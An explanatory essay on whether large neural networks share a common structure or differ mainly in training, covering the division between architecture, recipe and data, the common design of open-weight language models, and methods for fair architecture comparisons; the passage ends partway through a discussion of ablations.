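# Whether large neural networks share a common structure or differ mainly in how they are trained

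## What counts as architecture, training recipe and data

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that turn an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Training on examples, rather than a programmer, sets the details of the calculation. Image classifiers, image generators and chatbots all use neural networks. Two networks can differ in many respects at once, and researchers disagree about how much of the resulting difference comes from the design of the calculation and how much from training. Settling this requires a rule for classifying each choice as design or training, and several common choices do not fit clearly into either category.

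### Networks and their training

A network consists of layers. In the simplest networks, each layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of adjustable numbers W, called weights, adds up the products and applies an activation function σ, which gives σ(Wx). The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights. The activation function is a fixed rule applied to each number separately. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

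Training starts from random weights. The network processes a batch of examples, and a loss function combines the errors in its outputs into a single number. Calculus then gives the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The optimiser is the rule that uses the gradient to update the weights. The simplest optimiser, gradient descent, multiplies the gradient by a small number called the learning rate, subtracts the result from the weights, and repeats the process. One pass through the whole dataset is called an epoch.

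Regularisation is any technique that discourages a network from fitting accidental features of its training examples. Weight decay, for instance, pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. Augmentation alters the examples, such as by cropping, flipping or blending images, so that the network rarely trains on exactly the same one twice. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their basic training, called pretraining, usually consists of predicting the next token. Developers then train the resulting base model further, for example on conversations, which is called post-training.

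### The division

An architecture A is a fixed plan of computation. It defines a family of functions f_A(x; w), one for every possible setting of the weights w. The training recipe R, the data D and the random seed s then select one member of the family:

w = Train(A, R, D, s)

The training recipe includes the optimiser, loss, learning rate, regularisation and training length. The seed fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The architecture determines which functions the network can compute and also shapes the gradients that training follows.

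Other papers divide these factors slightly differently. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) separates architecture, data, task and learning rule, where task means the loss and learning rule covers the update, the initialisation and the learning rate. Task and learning rule together make up the recipe. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) writes accuracy as f(A, T, N), a function of architecture, training setting and measurement noise, which includes variation from the random seed. A hyperparameter is any setting that the experimenter chooses, including the number of layers as well as the learning rate, so the word is not a synonym for recipe in any of these schemes.

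### Hard cases

A setting belongs to the architecture if changing it in a trained network, without changing the weights, changes the output for a given input. The activation function is therefore part of the architecture, even though programmers often set it in the same configuration file as the learning rate. Depth (the number of layers) and width (how many numbers each layer produces) are too, since the old weights would not fit the new network. However, Simon and colleagues recount that under the standard way of setting up a network, the best learning rate falls as width grows, so an experimenter who widens a network and keeps the old learning rate may also have worsened the recipe.

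Dropout switches off random units during training and leaves them all on afterwards, which makes it part of the training recipe. Batch normalisation is harder to classify. During training, it rescales the numbers inside a network using the mean and spread of the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. After training, engineers can merge it into the preceding convolution (a layer that applies the same small set of weights at every position of its input), as *Reparameterized Multi-Resolution Convolutions for Long Sequence Modelling* (2024) explains. Batch normalisation conventionally counts as architecture because it appears in the list of layers, but much of its effect comes through training.

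Weight tying counts as architecture because it forces several weights to share one value, which shrinks the family of functions the network can compute. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) describes architectures as hard constraints that set some weights to zero and tie others together. A convolution, for example, is a fully connected layer (one in which every input number feeds every output number) with most of its weights set to zero and the rest tied.

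The rule for drawing starting weights belongs to the recipe, and the particular draw belongs to the seed. The 2015 paper also describes a case where the line between starting weights and training breaks down. If an experimenter optimises the starting weights and sets the learning rates to zero, the training set no longer matters, because the starting point is already the solution. The paper does not pursue this option, citing "philosophical vertigo". A milder version is routine in post-training, which starts from pretrained weights that already reflect the earlier data and recipe. Reusing a seed across two architectures is also an imperfect control, because a random number generator produces its numbers in order, and an added layer can use some of them and shift all the later draws.

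The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, runs before the network does, so it fits most naturally under data. But its vocabulary fixes the shape of the network's first and last layers, and it changes the unit in which researchers report loss. If one tokenizer cuts a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 3.0 per token, and another cuts it into 125 tokens with an average of 2.4, the total loss is 300 in both cases, so the lower average does not mean better prediction. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) presents reference language models that differ only in their pretraining dataset within each matched comparison, and it uses one tokenizer throughout. It warns that the tokenizer is still not neutral, since another one might change how the datasets compare.

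Augmentation changes the examples, so it could be counted as data, but image researchers usually count it as part of the recipe. Wightman and colleagues list crops, flips and image blending alongside the learning rate. Their loss also depends on the blending. When an image mixes a dog with a cat, they train the network as if both labels were fully present. Either classification is defensible, but when an image recognition paper credits a gain to "the recipe", that recipe generally includes augmentation.

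### Same functions, different solutions

A network's architecture affects how it trains as well as what it can compute, as deep linear networks show. A deep linear network is an ordinary network without activation functions, so it is a chain of matrix multiplications, f(x; w) = W_L⋯W₂W₁x. The product of these matrices is itself a single matrix, so if the middle layers are wide enough, ten layers can express exactly what one can. Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, call these networks trivial in expressiveness but far from trivial in training. Any difference between two of them must come from how training changes the weights.

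A simple case has two inputs and one training example, x = (2, 1) with target 2. Every pair of coefficients with 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 fits it perfectly. Ordinary linear regression trained by gradient descent from zero moves only in the direction (2, 1) and stops at (0.8, 0.4). A second model replaces each coefficient with a difference of two squares, β = u² − v², and trains u and v instead. It can express the same functions. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Golan and colleagues, 2019) analyses it as a "diagonal" linear network. The gradient for u is proportional to u, so a coefficient moves faster as its weights grow. If every weight starts at 0.01, the network's output also starts at zero, but training with very small steps ends near (0.995, 0.010). Although the two models have the same data, loss, optimiser and starting function, on a new input (0, 1) the regression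 predicts 0.4 and the diagonal network about 0.01.

If the diagonal network's weights start at 10 instead, it ends at about (0.8, 0.4), like the regression. Woodworth and colleagues prove more generally that, among solutions that fit the data, small starting weights lead to the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to use few inputs, and large starting weights lead to the one with the smallest sum of squares. The effect of a recipe setting therefore depends on the architecture, which statisticians call an interaction.

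Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, prove a similar result for two familiar architectures. Fully connected and full-width convolutional linear networks can both express every linear classifier. When a linear rule can separate the data and training converges, gradient descent takes the fully connected network to the separator with the widest margin between the classes, whatever the network's depth. It takes the convolutional network towards separators built from few frequencies, and this preference strengthens with depth. A network's tendency to prefer some solutions that fit the data over others is called its inductive bias.

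The same mathematics makes it hard to separate architecture from optimiser. Cohen and Razin derive that, for small balanced starting weights and very small steps, adding linear layers acts like training a single layer with an optimiser that takes larger steps in directions it has already travelled. *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (2018) proves that no fixed regulariser can produce this effect. Image recognition has a practical counterpart. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *RepVGG*, train a network with parallel branches and merge them into a plain stack of convolutions after training. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Re-parameterizing Your Optimizers rather than Architectures*, leave the branches out of the final training run. Two parallel convolutions with fixed scales a and b are equivalent to a single convolution W′ = aW₁ + bW₂. By the chain rule, one step of gradient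 descent on the pair moves W′ a² + b² times as far as a step on W′ alone would. A single convolution that starts at the same W′ and multiplies its gradients by that factor will therefore match the pair after every step. Whether the factor counts as architecture or as recipe depends on how one writes the network down. The equivalence is exact only when the branches are linear, and batch normalisation inside them breaks it.

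### Three claims in one question

The question of whether large neural networks share a common structure or differ mainly in their training combines three claims. The *common design* claim is that developers use similar designs for large models. The *training dominance* claim is that the differences between models come mainly from training recipe and data. The *convergence* claim is that networks with different architectures become alike after training. Evidence for one of these claims is often mistaken for evidence for another.

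A single architecture can reach different solutions, as the diagonal network does from small and large starting weights, so a shared design does not guarantee convergence. A shared design also does not show that training explains most of the differences between models, because two models can follow the same design at very different sizes, and loss falls predictably with size. If every large model had exactly the same design, design could explain none of the differences among them, but we still would not know how much a different design would have changed the results.

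Training can matter more than architecture even when networks have different designs. Simon and colleagues report that convolutional networks and transformers, which move information between parts of an image in different ways, perform similarly on vision tasks once compute, data size and recipe match. The recipe can also make a large difference within one design. Wightman and colleagues report 80.4% accuracy for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, under their own recipe, compared with a published 75.3% for the same architecture. Neither result shows that the networks are alike in anything beyond their scores. Strong training effects can also make models of one family differ from each other. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) reports such an effect in its title, but its "recipe" combines the post-training algorithm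 with its data and output format, and the experiment does not separate them.

Convergence does not require a common design. Simon and colleagues cite image generators built on two different architectures, the U-Net and the transformer, that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Convergence also gives no particular support to training dominance. In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) start from experiments in which networks with different architectures, optimisers and regularisation move through nearly the same small region of possible predictions during training, and they attribute this to the task. If changing the optimiser matters as little as changing the architecture, the finding gives no reason to single out the training recipe as the source of any remaining differences.

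### What "behaviour" can mean

All three claims also depend on what one measures. The most common measure for language models is pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token on general text. A benchmark score, such as the share of test questions answered correctly, is closer to what users care about but usually mixes several abilities. One can also test a specific skill, compare errors on individual examples, or examine the representations, the lists of numbers that the middle layers produce. The stage of training at which one measures matters too. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares architectures on base models, on the grounds that post-training would add differences of its own.

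The answers need not agree. BabyLM, a yearly competition in training language models on little text, averages nine metrics into a total. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading entries from September 2026, whose totals ranged from 40.67 to 42.25. Their scores on a test of tracking objects as they move ranged from 16.59 to 29.40. Models with equal scores on a single test can still make different mistakes. If two classifiers are each right on 80% of images but never wrong on the same image, then on 40% of the images one is right and the other is wrong.

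Two networks can represent inputs differently even when they give the same output for every input. In a two-layer linear network, multiplying the first layer's weights W₁ by any invertible matrix M and the second layer's weights W₂ by its inverse leaves the output unchanged, because W₂M⁻¹MW₁ = W₂W₁, but it can change every hidden activation. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyzes this separation of function from representation mathematically in deep linear networks. Whether the two networks' hidden representations count as similar depends on whether the similarity measure ignores transformations like M. Simon and colleagues note that evidence for convergence among large models depends heavily on the choice of measure.

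## The design that large language models have in common

The claim that large language models share a design is easiest to check for open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained weights and the size of every part. Many of these models follow the design of Meta's Llama series, which began in 2023 and revised the original 2017 transformer. Models released in 2025 and 2026 have replaced large parts of that design, so whether they still share one depends on how detailed the description is.

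### The standard block

The model first looks up each token in a table, which gives a list of numbers called an embedding. The length of the list is the model's width. Every position in the text keeps one such list from then on, and a stack of blocks updates it by adding to it. Researchers call these running totals the residual stream. Each block makes two additions to a running total h:

h ← h + Attention(Norm(h))

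h ← h + FeedForward(Norm(h))

Norm rescales the numbers to a standard size. The usual version, RMSNorm, divides them by the square root of their mean square and then multiplies each by a learned factor. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that magnitudes in a 128-layer transformer without normalisation would vary by a factor of 10³⁰, equivalent to growth of about 72% per layer. The 2017 transformer normalised the running total after each addition. Normalising the input to each layer instead leaves the running total unchanged, which makes training more stable and allows higher learning rates.

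The attention layer moves information between positions. Three weight matrices turn each position's numbers into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each, gives a score. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer averages the values using those weights. A final matrix maps the result back to the model's width. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, since the model has to predict what comes next. Many of these calculations, called heads, run in parallel.

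Dot products alone contain no information about word order. Rotary position encoding adds it by rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key. At position m, pair i turns by the angle m·θ^(−2i/d), where d is the length of the query and θ is a constant. The dot product of a rotated query and key then depends on the distance between their positions, not on where they appear in the text, as *Sensitivity-Positional Co-Localization in GQA Transformers* (2026) explains. In Llama 3.1 8B, where θ is 500,000 and d is 128, the fastest pair turns one radian per token, while the slowest needs about 2.6 million tokens for a full turn.

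During text generation, the model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Grouped-query attention makes this cache smaller by having several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so its cache is a quarter of the size it would be if each query head had its own keys and values.

The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), which uses a Llama-style network as its test model, gives the usual form, called SwiGLU:

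FeedForward(x) = W_down[SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x]

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The layer is called "gated" because one list scales the other. After the last block, a final RMSNorm and one more matrix produce a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities (*Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks*, 2026).

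OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) already had the same overall plan, including normalisation before each layer, but it used absolute positions and gave each head its own keys and values. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) lists further differences from Llama: GPT-2 has two feed-forward matrices instead of three, the ungated activation function GELU, a normalisation that also subtracts the mean, and added constants called biases. Later families made smaller changes. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes 23 models from six families, released between 2023 and 2025. Of these models, Qwen2.5 keeps biases in the queries, keys and values, and Gemma 2 normalises after each layer as well as before it.

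### Departures in 2025 and 2026

Most recent departures from this design make models more efficient to run. A mixture of experts replaces one feed-forward network with many, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Sebastian Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* gives the example of DeepSeek V3, which sends each token through nine of more than 250 experts per layer and so uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time. According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, every major open-weight model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 uses a mixture of experts.

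Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because the model compares each new token with all earlier ones. Sliding-window layers cover only recent tokens. Gemma 3, for instance, has five layers with a window of 1,024 tokens for every layer that covers the whole text. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, compresses keys and values before storing them. Sparse attention uses a quick scoring step to choose which earlier tokens to attend to, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines it with compression of the stored entries. Position encoding has also become less uniform. Gemma 4 uses only a quarter of the rotary frequencies in its full-attention layers, as *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) explains.

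Hybrid models replace most attention layers with linear layers, which keep a fixed-size memory and update it with each token. Kimi Linear has three linear layers for each attention layer, according to *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025).

A few developers have also changed the residual stream and the order of the layers. DeepSeek-V4 replaces the single running total with several parallel ones and mixes them with learned weights. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer network with a 20-layer encoder, a 20-layer decoder and an added memory component called Engram. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of published designs, includes Nanbeige 4.2 3B, which runs the same stack of 22 layers twice. It also includes ZAYA1-8B, which uses a compressed form of attention with convolutions.

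Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts the mechanisms used in the gallery's 138 models as of early December 2026. Of these models, 96 use grouped-query attention or a close relative, and another 36 use latent attention or a relative of it. Only four still give each query head its own keys and values. Sliding-window or similar local layers appear in 46 models, and linear or other recurrent layers appear in 32. Only one of those 32, xLSTM 7B, has no attention.

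### Llama 3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra

Barber (2026), in *LLMs are complicated now*, picks Meta's Llama 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra as two of the best open models of their eras. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) give the models' dimensions.

| Part | Llama 3 405B | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 405 billion | 550 billion |
| Weights used per token | 405 billion | 55 billion |
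| Width | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| Layers that mix tokens | 126 attention | 12 attention, 48 Mamba-2 |
| Feed-forward layers | 126, with one network each | 48, with 512 experts each |
| Query heads | 128 | 64 |
| Key-value heads | 8 | 2 |
| Position encoding | Rotary | None |
| Numbers cached per token | 258,048 | 6,144 |

Llama's developers report 126 layers and Nemotron's report 108, but they count differently. Each of Llama's 126 layers contains both an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Nemotron's 108 are single layers, which Raschka breaks down into 48 Mamba-2, 48 expert and 12 attention layers.

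The last row of the table follows from the other dimensions. Each key and each value has 128 numbers, so Llama stores 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 numbers per token and Nemotron stores 12 × 2 × 128 × 2, which is 42 times fewer. Nemotron's Mamba-2 layers, which are linear layers, add a memory that stays the same size however long the text is. They also process tokens in order, which gives the model information about position without rotary encoding.

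Nemotron's expert layers work on compressed inputs. One matrix shortens each token's list of numbers before the experts process it, and another restores the list to full length afterwards. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes this method for the smaller model whose design Ultra extends. In Ultra, the list shrinks from 8,192 numbers to 2,048. Shortening the list reduces the time spent reading expert weights and moving data between chips, and NVIDIA uses the savings to run more experts. Each token passes through 22 of the 512 experts, plus a shared expert that is always active.

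The experts do not appear to be gated either. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that the smallest of the three models uses a squared ReLU instead of SwiGLU, and Ultra's dimensions suggest that its experts are ungated too. With two matrices of 2,048 × 5,120 per expert, Ultra's 48 expert layers hold about 515 billion weights. Gating would require a third matrix and raise that to about 773 billion, well above the model's total of 550 billion.

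Both models still add to a residual stream, use RMSNorm, and share keys and values among query heads. Both also follow each token-mixing layer with one that processes each token separately, with a few exceptions in Nemotron. Both learn by predicting the next token, although Nemotron also learns to predict tokens further ahead.

Raschka emphasises this continuity, finding GPT-2 surprisingly similar in structure to DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 and asking whether developers are just "polishing the same architectural foundations". Barber stresses the change from Llama's uniform stack to models with many kinds of attention and routing. The disagreement is mostly about the level of description. GPT-2 and Nemotron are both residual stacks that alternate between mixing tokens and processing them separately. But only a fifth of Nemotron's token-mixing layers use attention, which substantively changes what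 the network computes. Full attention keeps an entry for every earlier token, whereas a fixed-size memory has to compress or discard information as the text grows. The models therefore share a broad plan, but the Llama block no longer describes all the leading open models.

### How far training has converged

Published optimiser choices vary even less than published architectures. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2026) lists the optimisers of prominent language models, including the 28 that scored highest on one index of general ability. Every disclosed optimiser is a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to set a separate step size for each weight. AdamW applies weight decay separately from that step. Muon adjusts the update to a whole weight matrix at once, and the models that use it still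 train their bias terms with AdamW.

The settings vary more. Most entries that give Adam's two averaging constants use 0.9 and 0.95, but peak learning rates range from 0.00006 to 0.001. Some of this variation is expected, because the best learning rate depends on a network's width. Developers are also still changing their training methods. DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4, and NVIDIA used 4-bit numbers for most of the matrix multiplications in Ultra's pretraining. Several developers on the list do not disclose their optimiser.

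### Does the shared design explain the strength?

One might conclude from these similarities that the design is what makes the models strong. That argument needs three premises:

1. Nearly all strong language models share the design.
2. Models with other designs have had a comparable chance to become strong, and few have done so.
3. Nothing else that strong models have in common explains their strength equally well.

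The evidence that strong models share a design comes almost entirely from open-weight releases, because the designs of the leading closed models are largely undisclosed. Raschka explains in *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* that the gallery relies on public configurations and technical reports. It has no entry for Claude or Gemini, and its only OpenAI models are GPT-2 and the open-weight GPT-OSS. The closed models may well be transformers with expert layers, but there isn't enough public information to confirm it.

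Other designs have also probably not had a comparable chance. Suppose that 95 of 100 projects use the standard design and that a fifth of projects succeed regardless of design. Then 19 of the 20 strong models will have the standard design, even though it made no difference. Real budgets are at least as lopsided as this. The gallery's one model without attention has 7 billion weights, while its largest model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion. The scarcity of strong attention-free models is therefore weak evidence of how good one would be with equal funding. Hybrids have had a better chance, since Kimi K3 is a hybrid.

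Imitation further weakens the evidence, because the 138 gallery entries do not all reflect independent decisions. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* reports that Zhipu AI built DeepSeek's sparse attention into GLM-5 in February 2026. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* records that Fireworks' Ember-1 inherits the architecture of Kimi K3. Developers presumably copy what they expect to work, so copying is still weak evidence of a design's quality, but ten models descended from one design provide much less evidence than ten teams arriving at it separately.

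Some choices may have spread because they suit existing chips and software. Barber points out that a team can practically test a new kind of attention that runs 10% slower than the old one, but probably not one that runs ten times slower. A new variant therefore needs partly optimised code before anyone can tell whether it is worth exploring, while the standard parts already have such code. Meta says it adopted grouped-query attention in Llama 3 to speed up text generation and shrink the cache. Suiting the hardware can also make a model stronger, because a cheaper design lets a developer train a larger model, or train it for longer, on the same budget. However, that advantage would depend on current hardware and might disappear on different machines.

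Survivorship is harder to assess because developers rarely publish failed designs. MiniMax is a partial exception. *LLM Architecture Evolution* notes that the company's M2 model returned from linear to full attention. This is some evidence that developers keep full attention for its performance and not only out of habit, although one reversal could also reflect the particular linear layer or the software available for it. Other developers have since released many more hybrids.

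The weakest premise is that nothing else explains the models' strength. Strong models also share very large training budgets, trillions of tokens of text and a small set of optimisers, so by the same reasoning, one could credit the optimiser Adam as readily as attention. Weaker models share the design too. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 uses the same kind of block as the 405-billion-parameter version. Meta made few changes to the architecture for Llama 3 and attributes its gains over earlier versions mainly to better and more diverse data and to larger scale. That is the developer's own assessment, not a controlled test, but it shows that models can improve a great deal while their design stays nearly fixed.

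Nemotron 3 Ultra provides more direct evidence that a model does not need attention in every block to match the accuracy of models that have it. NVIDIA reports that it is about as accurate as GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, which use attention throughout, and that in one long-output test it generated text 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1 and 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6. The comparison cannot show which design is better, because the three models also differ in size, data and training.

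## How to make a fair comparison between networks

Wightman and colleagues write accuracy as f(A, T, N), where A is the architecture, T is the training recipe and N is noise. It is hard to isolate the effect of architecture by changing A and holding T fixed, because the recipe that gives the highest accuracy usually differs between architectures. Any recipe that two networks share will probably suit one better than the other.

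The choice of training recipe can change which of two networks scores higher. "ResNet strikes back" compares a recipe tuned for ResNet-50 with one tuned for DeiT-S, a vision transformer with a similar number of weights. Both recipes last 300 epochs and use the same batch size. With the ResNet recipe, ResNet-50 scores 79.9% and DeiT-S 79.6%. With the DeiT recipe, ResNet-50 scores 79.2% and DeiT-S 80.4%.

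### Shared recipes and separate tuning

The estimand is the quantity an experiment is meant to measure. With a shared recipe T, the estimand is f(A₁, T) − f(A₂, T), the effect of changing only the architecture. With separate tuning, it is f(A₁, T*(A₁)) − f(A₂, T*(A₂)), the gap between the two designs when each is trained with its own best recipe. For ResNet-50 minus DeiT-S, the shared-recipe difference is +0.3 points under one recipe and −1.2 under the other, and the separately tuned difference is −0.5. An engineer who wants to put a new design into an existing training pipeline needs the shared-recipe figure for that pipeline, while someone choosing a design for a long project, with time to tune it, needs the separately tuned figure.

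The reason to tune each network separately is that an untuned setting can decide the result. *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues) sorts hyperparameters by their role in an experiment. Scientific hyperparameters are the ones whose effect is being measured. Nuisance hyperparameters need to be tuned again for each setting of the scientific ones, and fixed hyperparameters stay the same throughout. In a test of whether more layers help, depth is scientific and the learning rate is a nuisance, because the best learning rate generally depends on depth. The activation function can be fixed if the experimenter accepts that the conclusion may hold only for that function. Fixing a hyperparameter distorts the result most when it interacts strongly with the one being tested.

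When each architecture is tuned separately, the result depends on how thoroughly each was tuned. Nobody finds T*(A) exactly. Experimenters find the best of the recipes they try, and the best of many tends to beat the best of a few. Suppose two architectures are equally good, and randomly chosen recipes give each of them accuracies that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If one architecture is tuned with 100 recipes and the other with 10, the first will come out ahead by about half a point on average. A team that tunes its own design at length and copies its rival's settings from an old paper can therefore report a gain even when its design is no better. The same problem arises when researchers compare optimisers.

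Equal search budgets help, but the range of values searched may still contain good settings for only one of the networks. Godbole and colleagues recommend widening the range whenever the best value lies near its edge. They also warn that trying to tune more nuisance hyperparameters raises the risk of tuning them too little and reaching the wrong conclusion.

*Open-sci-ref-0.02* compares datasets by training models on each with the same recipe. Its researchers chose the recipe in trial runs of a 1.3-billion-weight model on two datasets, C4 and FineWeb-Edu, then used it on the others without retuning. They argue that tuning for each dataset would mix differences between datasets with differences in tuning effort and make the models less useful as common reference points. The same argument applies to comparing architectures. The researchers accept that their suite measures how each dataset performs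 under one recipe, not the best result anyone could get from that dataset, and that the recipe may suit C4 and FineWeb-Edu better than the rest.

To check the recipe, they compared their 1.7-billion-weight models with reference models from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Their models averaged 0.548 on C4, against 0.506 for the reference models, and 0.567 against 0.541 on FineWeb-Edu, with 300 billion training tokens rather than 350 billion. This shows that the recipe is strong on the two datasets used to choose it, but does not test whether it suits the others. In the final ranking, two datasets that played no part in the tuning finished ahead of FineWeb-Edu, so the tuning cannot have favored them. It could still have affected the order lower down.

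### Reusing a baseline's recipe

*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three compromises between using one shared recipe and tuning each network fully. They are designed for a public platform that records and reviews proposals for language model architectures. Each proposal is compared with a baseline at five compute budgets, using the same data and tokenizer. The option that needs the least compute uses the baseline's model size, token count, learning rate and batch size, and trains one model per budget, for a total of 5 runs. The intermediate option tries four to six model sizes per budget but keeps the baseline's learning rate and batch size, which takes 20 to 30 runs. The most thorough option also tunes the learning rate and batch size, which takes 320 to 480 runs if it tries every combination of four learning rates and four batch sizes.

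When a new design reuses the baseline's training recipe, the baseline is close to its best but the new design may not be. If the new design still wins, its advantage should be at least as large with a recipe of its own. If it loses, either the design or the recipe could be responsible. These low-compute tests are therefore better at confirming good designs than at ruling out bad ones, and they favor designs that resemble the baseline.

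Wang and colleagues tuned a training recipe for a 1-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5, which has three linear layers for every full-attention layer. They reused the recipe without further tuning for OLMo3, which has sliding-window layers in place of the linear ones. The search for Qwen3.5's recipe took about 1.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly eleven times as many as training the model once. After pretraining, Qwen3.5 had a loss of 2.488 and OLMo3 had a loss of 2.537. This result is ambiguous because Qwen3.5's lower loss could come from its design or from the tuning. Wang and colleagues do not use these runs to rank the two designs, because OLMo3 also received about 16% less compute.

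The borrowed recipe is unlikely to explain the whole gap in loss between the two networks, which is about 0.050, though it may well explain part of it. Across the eleven combinations of learning rate and batch size tried for Qwen3.5, loss ranged from 2.488 to 2.512, a spread of 0.024. Both designs were tuned at smaller sizes, and the formulas fitted to those runs put their best learning rates within about 7% of each other at this scale.

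### Carrying settings to other model sizes

Most teams can't afford a full search over training settings on a large model, so they tune a small one and use a rule to convert the settings. The best-known rule is muP, short for maximal update parametrisation. Each output of a layer is a sum over n inputs, where n is the width. The optimiser Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η, regardless of the gradient's size. These changes tend to line up with the inputs, so their effects add up, and one training step changes the sum by about η × n. In a network four times as wide, the sum would change four times as much per step, so muP divides the learning rate for the middle layers by four, for example from 0.004 at width 512 to 0.001 at width 2,048. It also adjusts the starting weights and the scale of the output layer.

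The argument covers width but not how the learning rate should change with training length, and an architecture with a new kind of layer may need its own derivation. A team that has a learning-rate rule for its familiar design but none for the new one has again tuned the two unequally.

Fitted formulas cover more factors but have less theory behind them. For Qwen3.5, Wang and colleagues estimate the best learning rate as 421 × M^(−0.408) × D^(−0.152), where M is the number of operations per token and D is the number of training tokens. A model that needs ten times as many operations per token should use about 39% of the learning rate. In the runs used for fitting, this formula missed the best measured learning rate by 35% on average, and the one for OLMo3 missed it by 23%. Both predicted loss much better, with average errors below 0.3%, because loss changes slowly near the best learning rate.

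The formula did worse on a much longer run. For the 1-billion-weight Qwen3.5, it recommended a learning rate of about 0.0008, but the best measured rate at the same batch size was 0.003. The recommended rate gave a loss of 2.512, compared with 2.488 at the best rate. If an experimenter had used the formula for Qwen3.5 alone, Qwen3.5's lead over OLMo3 would have shrunk by about half.

The same experiments show why a comparison should wait until training is complete. Runs with low learning rates were ahead for most of training, but the selected run, which used a higher rate, overtook them when the learning rate fell at the end of the schedule.

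### What to match

Even with good recipes, two architectures need a common budget. An experimenter can match the number of weights, the number of training examples, the arithmetic, the time or the memory, but rarely all of them together. Wightman and colleagues measured several image classifiers on the same type of GPU. These four need similar amounts of arithmetic per image:

| Network | Weights (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | Images per second | Peak memory (MB) |
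|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 4.1 | 2,537 | 1,155 |
| RegNetY-4GF | 20.6 | 4.0 | 1,691 | 1,585 |
| ViT-S | 22.0 | 4.6 | 1,762 | 682 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 19.0 | 4.2 | 561 | 5,058 |

EfficientNet-B4 has the fewest weights, yet it is the slowest by far and uses more than seven times as much memory as ViT-S. It works on larger images, which produce more intermediate numbers to store and move. Matching these networks by amount of arithmetic leaves a 4.5-fold difference in speed. Matching them by speed instead would require shrinking EfficientNet-B4, and the amount of arithmetic would no longer match.

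In language models, total training compute is C = M × D, where M is the number of operations per token and D is the number of training tokens. If a new layer increases M by 20%, the new model trains on 17% fewer tokens at equal compute, or uses 20% more compute at equal tokens. The number of weights is no better as a common measure, since running the same layers twice doubles the arithmetic without adding weights, and a mixture of experts adds weights with little extra arithmetic.

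Researchers often estimate training compute as six operations per weight per token. This can hide a mismatch in compute between networks because it leaves out the comparisons between tokens that attention makes. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* reports runs of the same 1.7-billion-weight model with texts of 4,096 and 16,384 tokens. The estimate gives both runs the same compute per token, but the longer texts need about 57% more operations per token when attention is counted, and they took 44% more GPU time on the same machine. An error of that size would matter a great deal in a comparison between attention and a linear layer.

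The right quantity to match depends on what is scarce, such as tokens for someone with little text or time for someone paying by the hour. Wang and colleagues match compute and use the balance between model size and tokens that suits each design. This seems the most defensible choice for a general claim about architecture, but matching compute still ignores speed, and a design that does less arithmetic can run slower on real hardware.

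### Interactions

A common way to find out what matters is an ablation, in which an experimenter removes or changes one component and keeps the rest fixed. Ablations are easy to misread when components interact. Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, trained ResNet-50 with two strengths of weight decay, with and without three other regularisation methods. These were RandAugment, which applies random changes to each image; label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than certain of each label; and dropout. They report these accuracies, each averaged over two runs:

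| | Weight decay 0.0001 | Weight decay 0.00004 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra regularisation | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| RandAugment, label smoothing and dropout | 82.2% | 82.7% |

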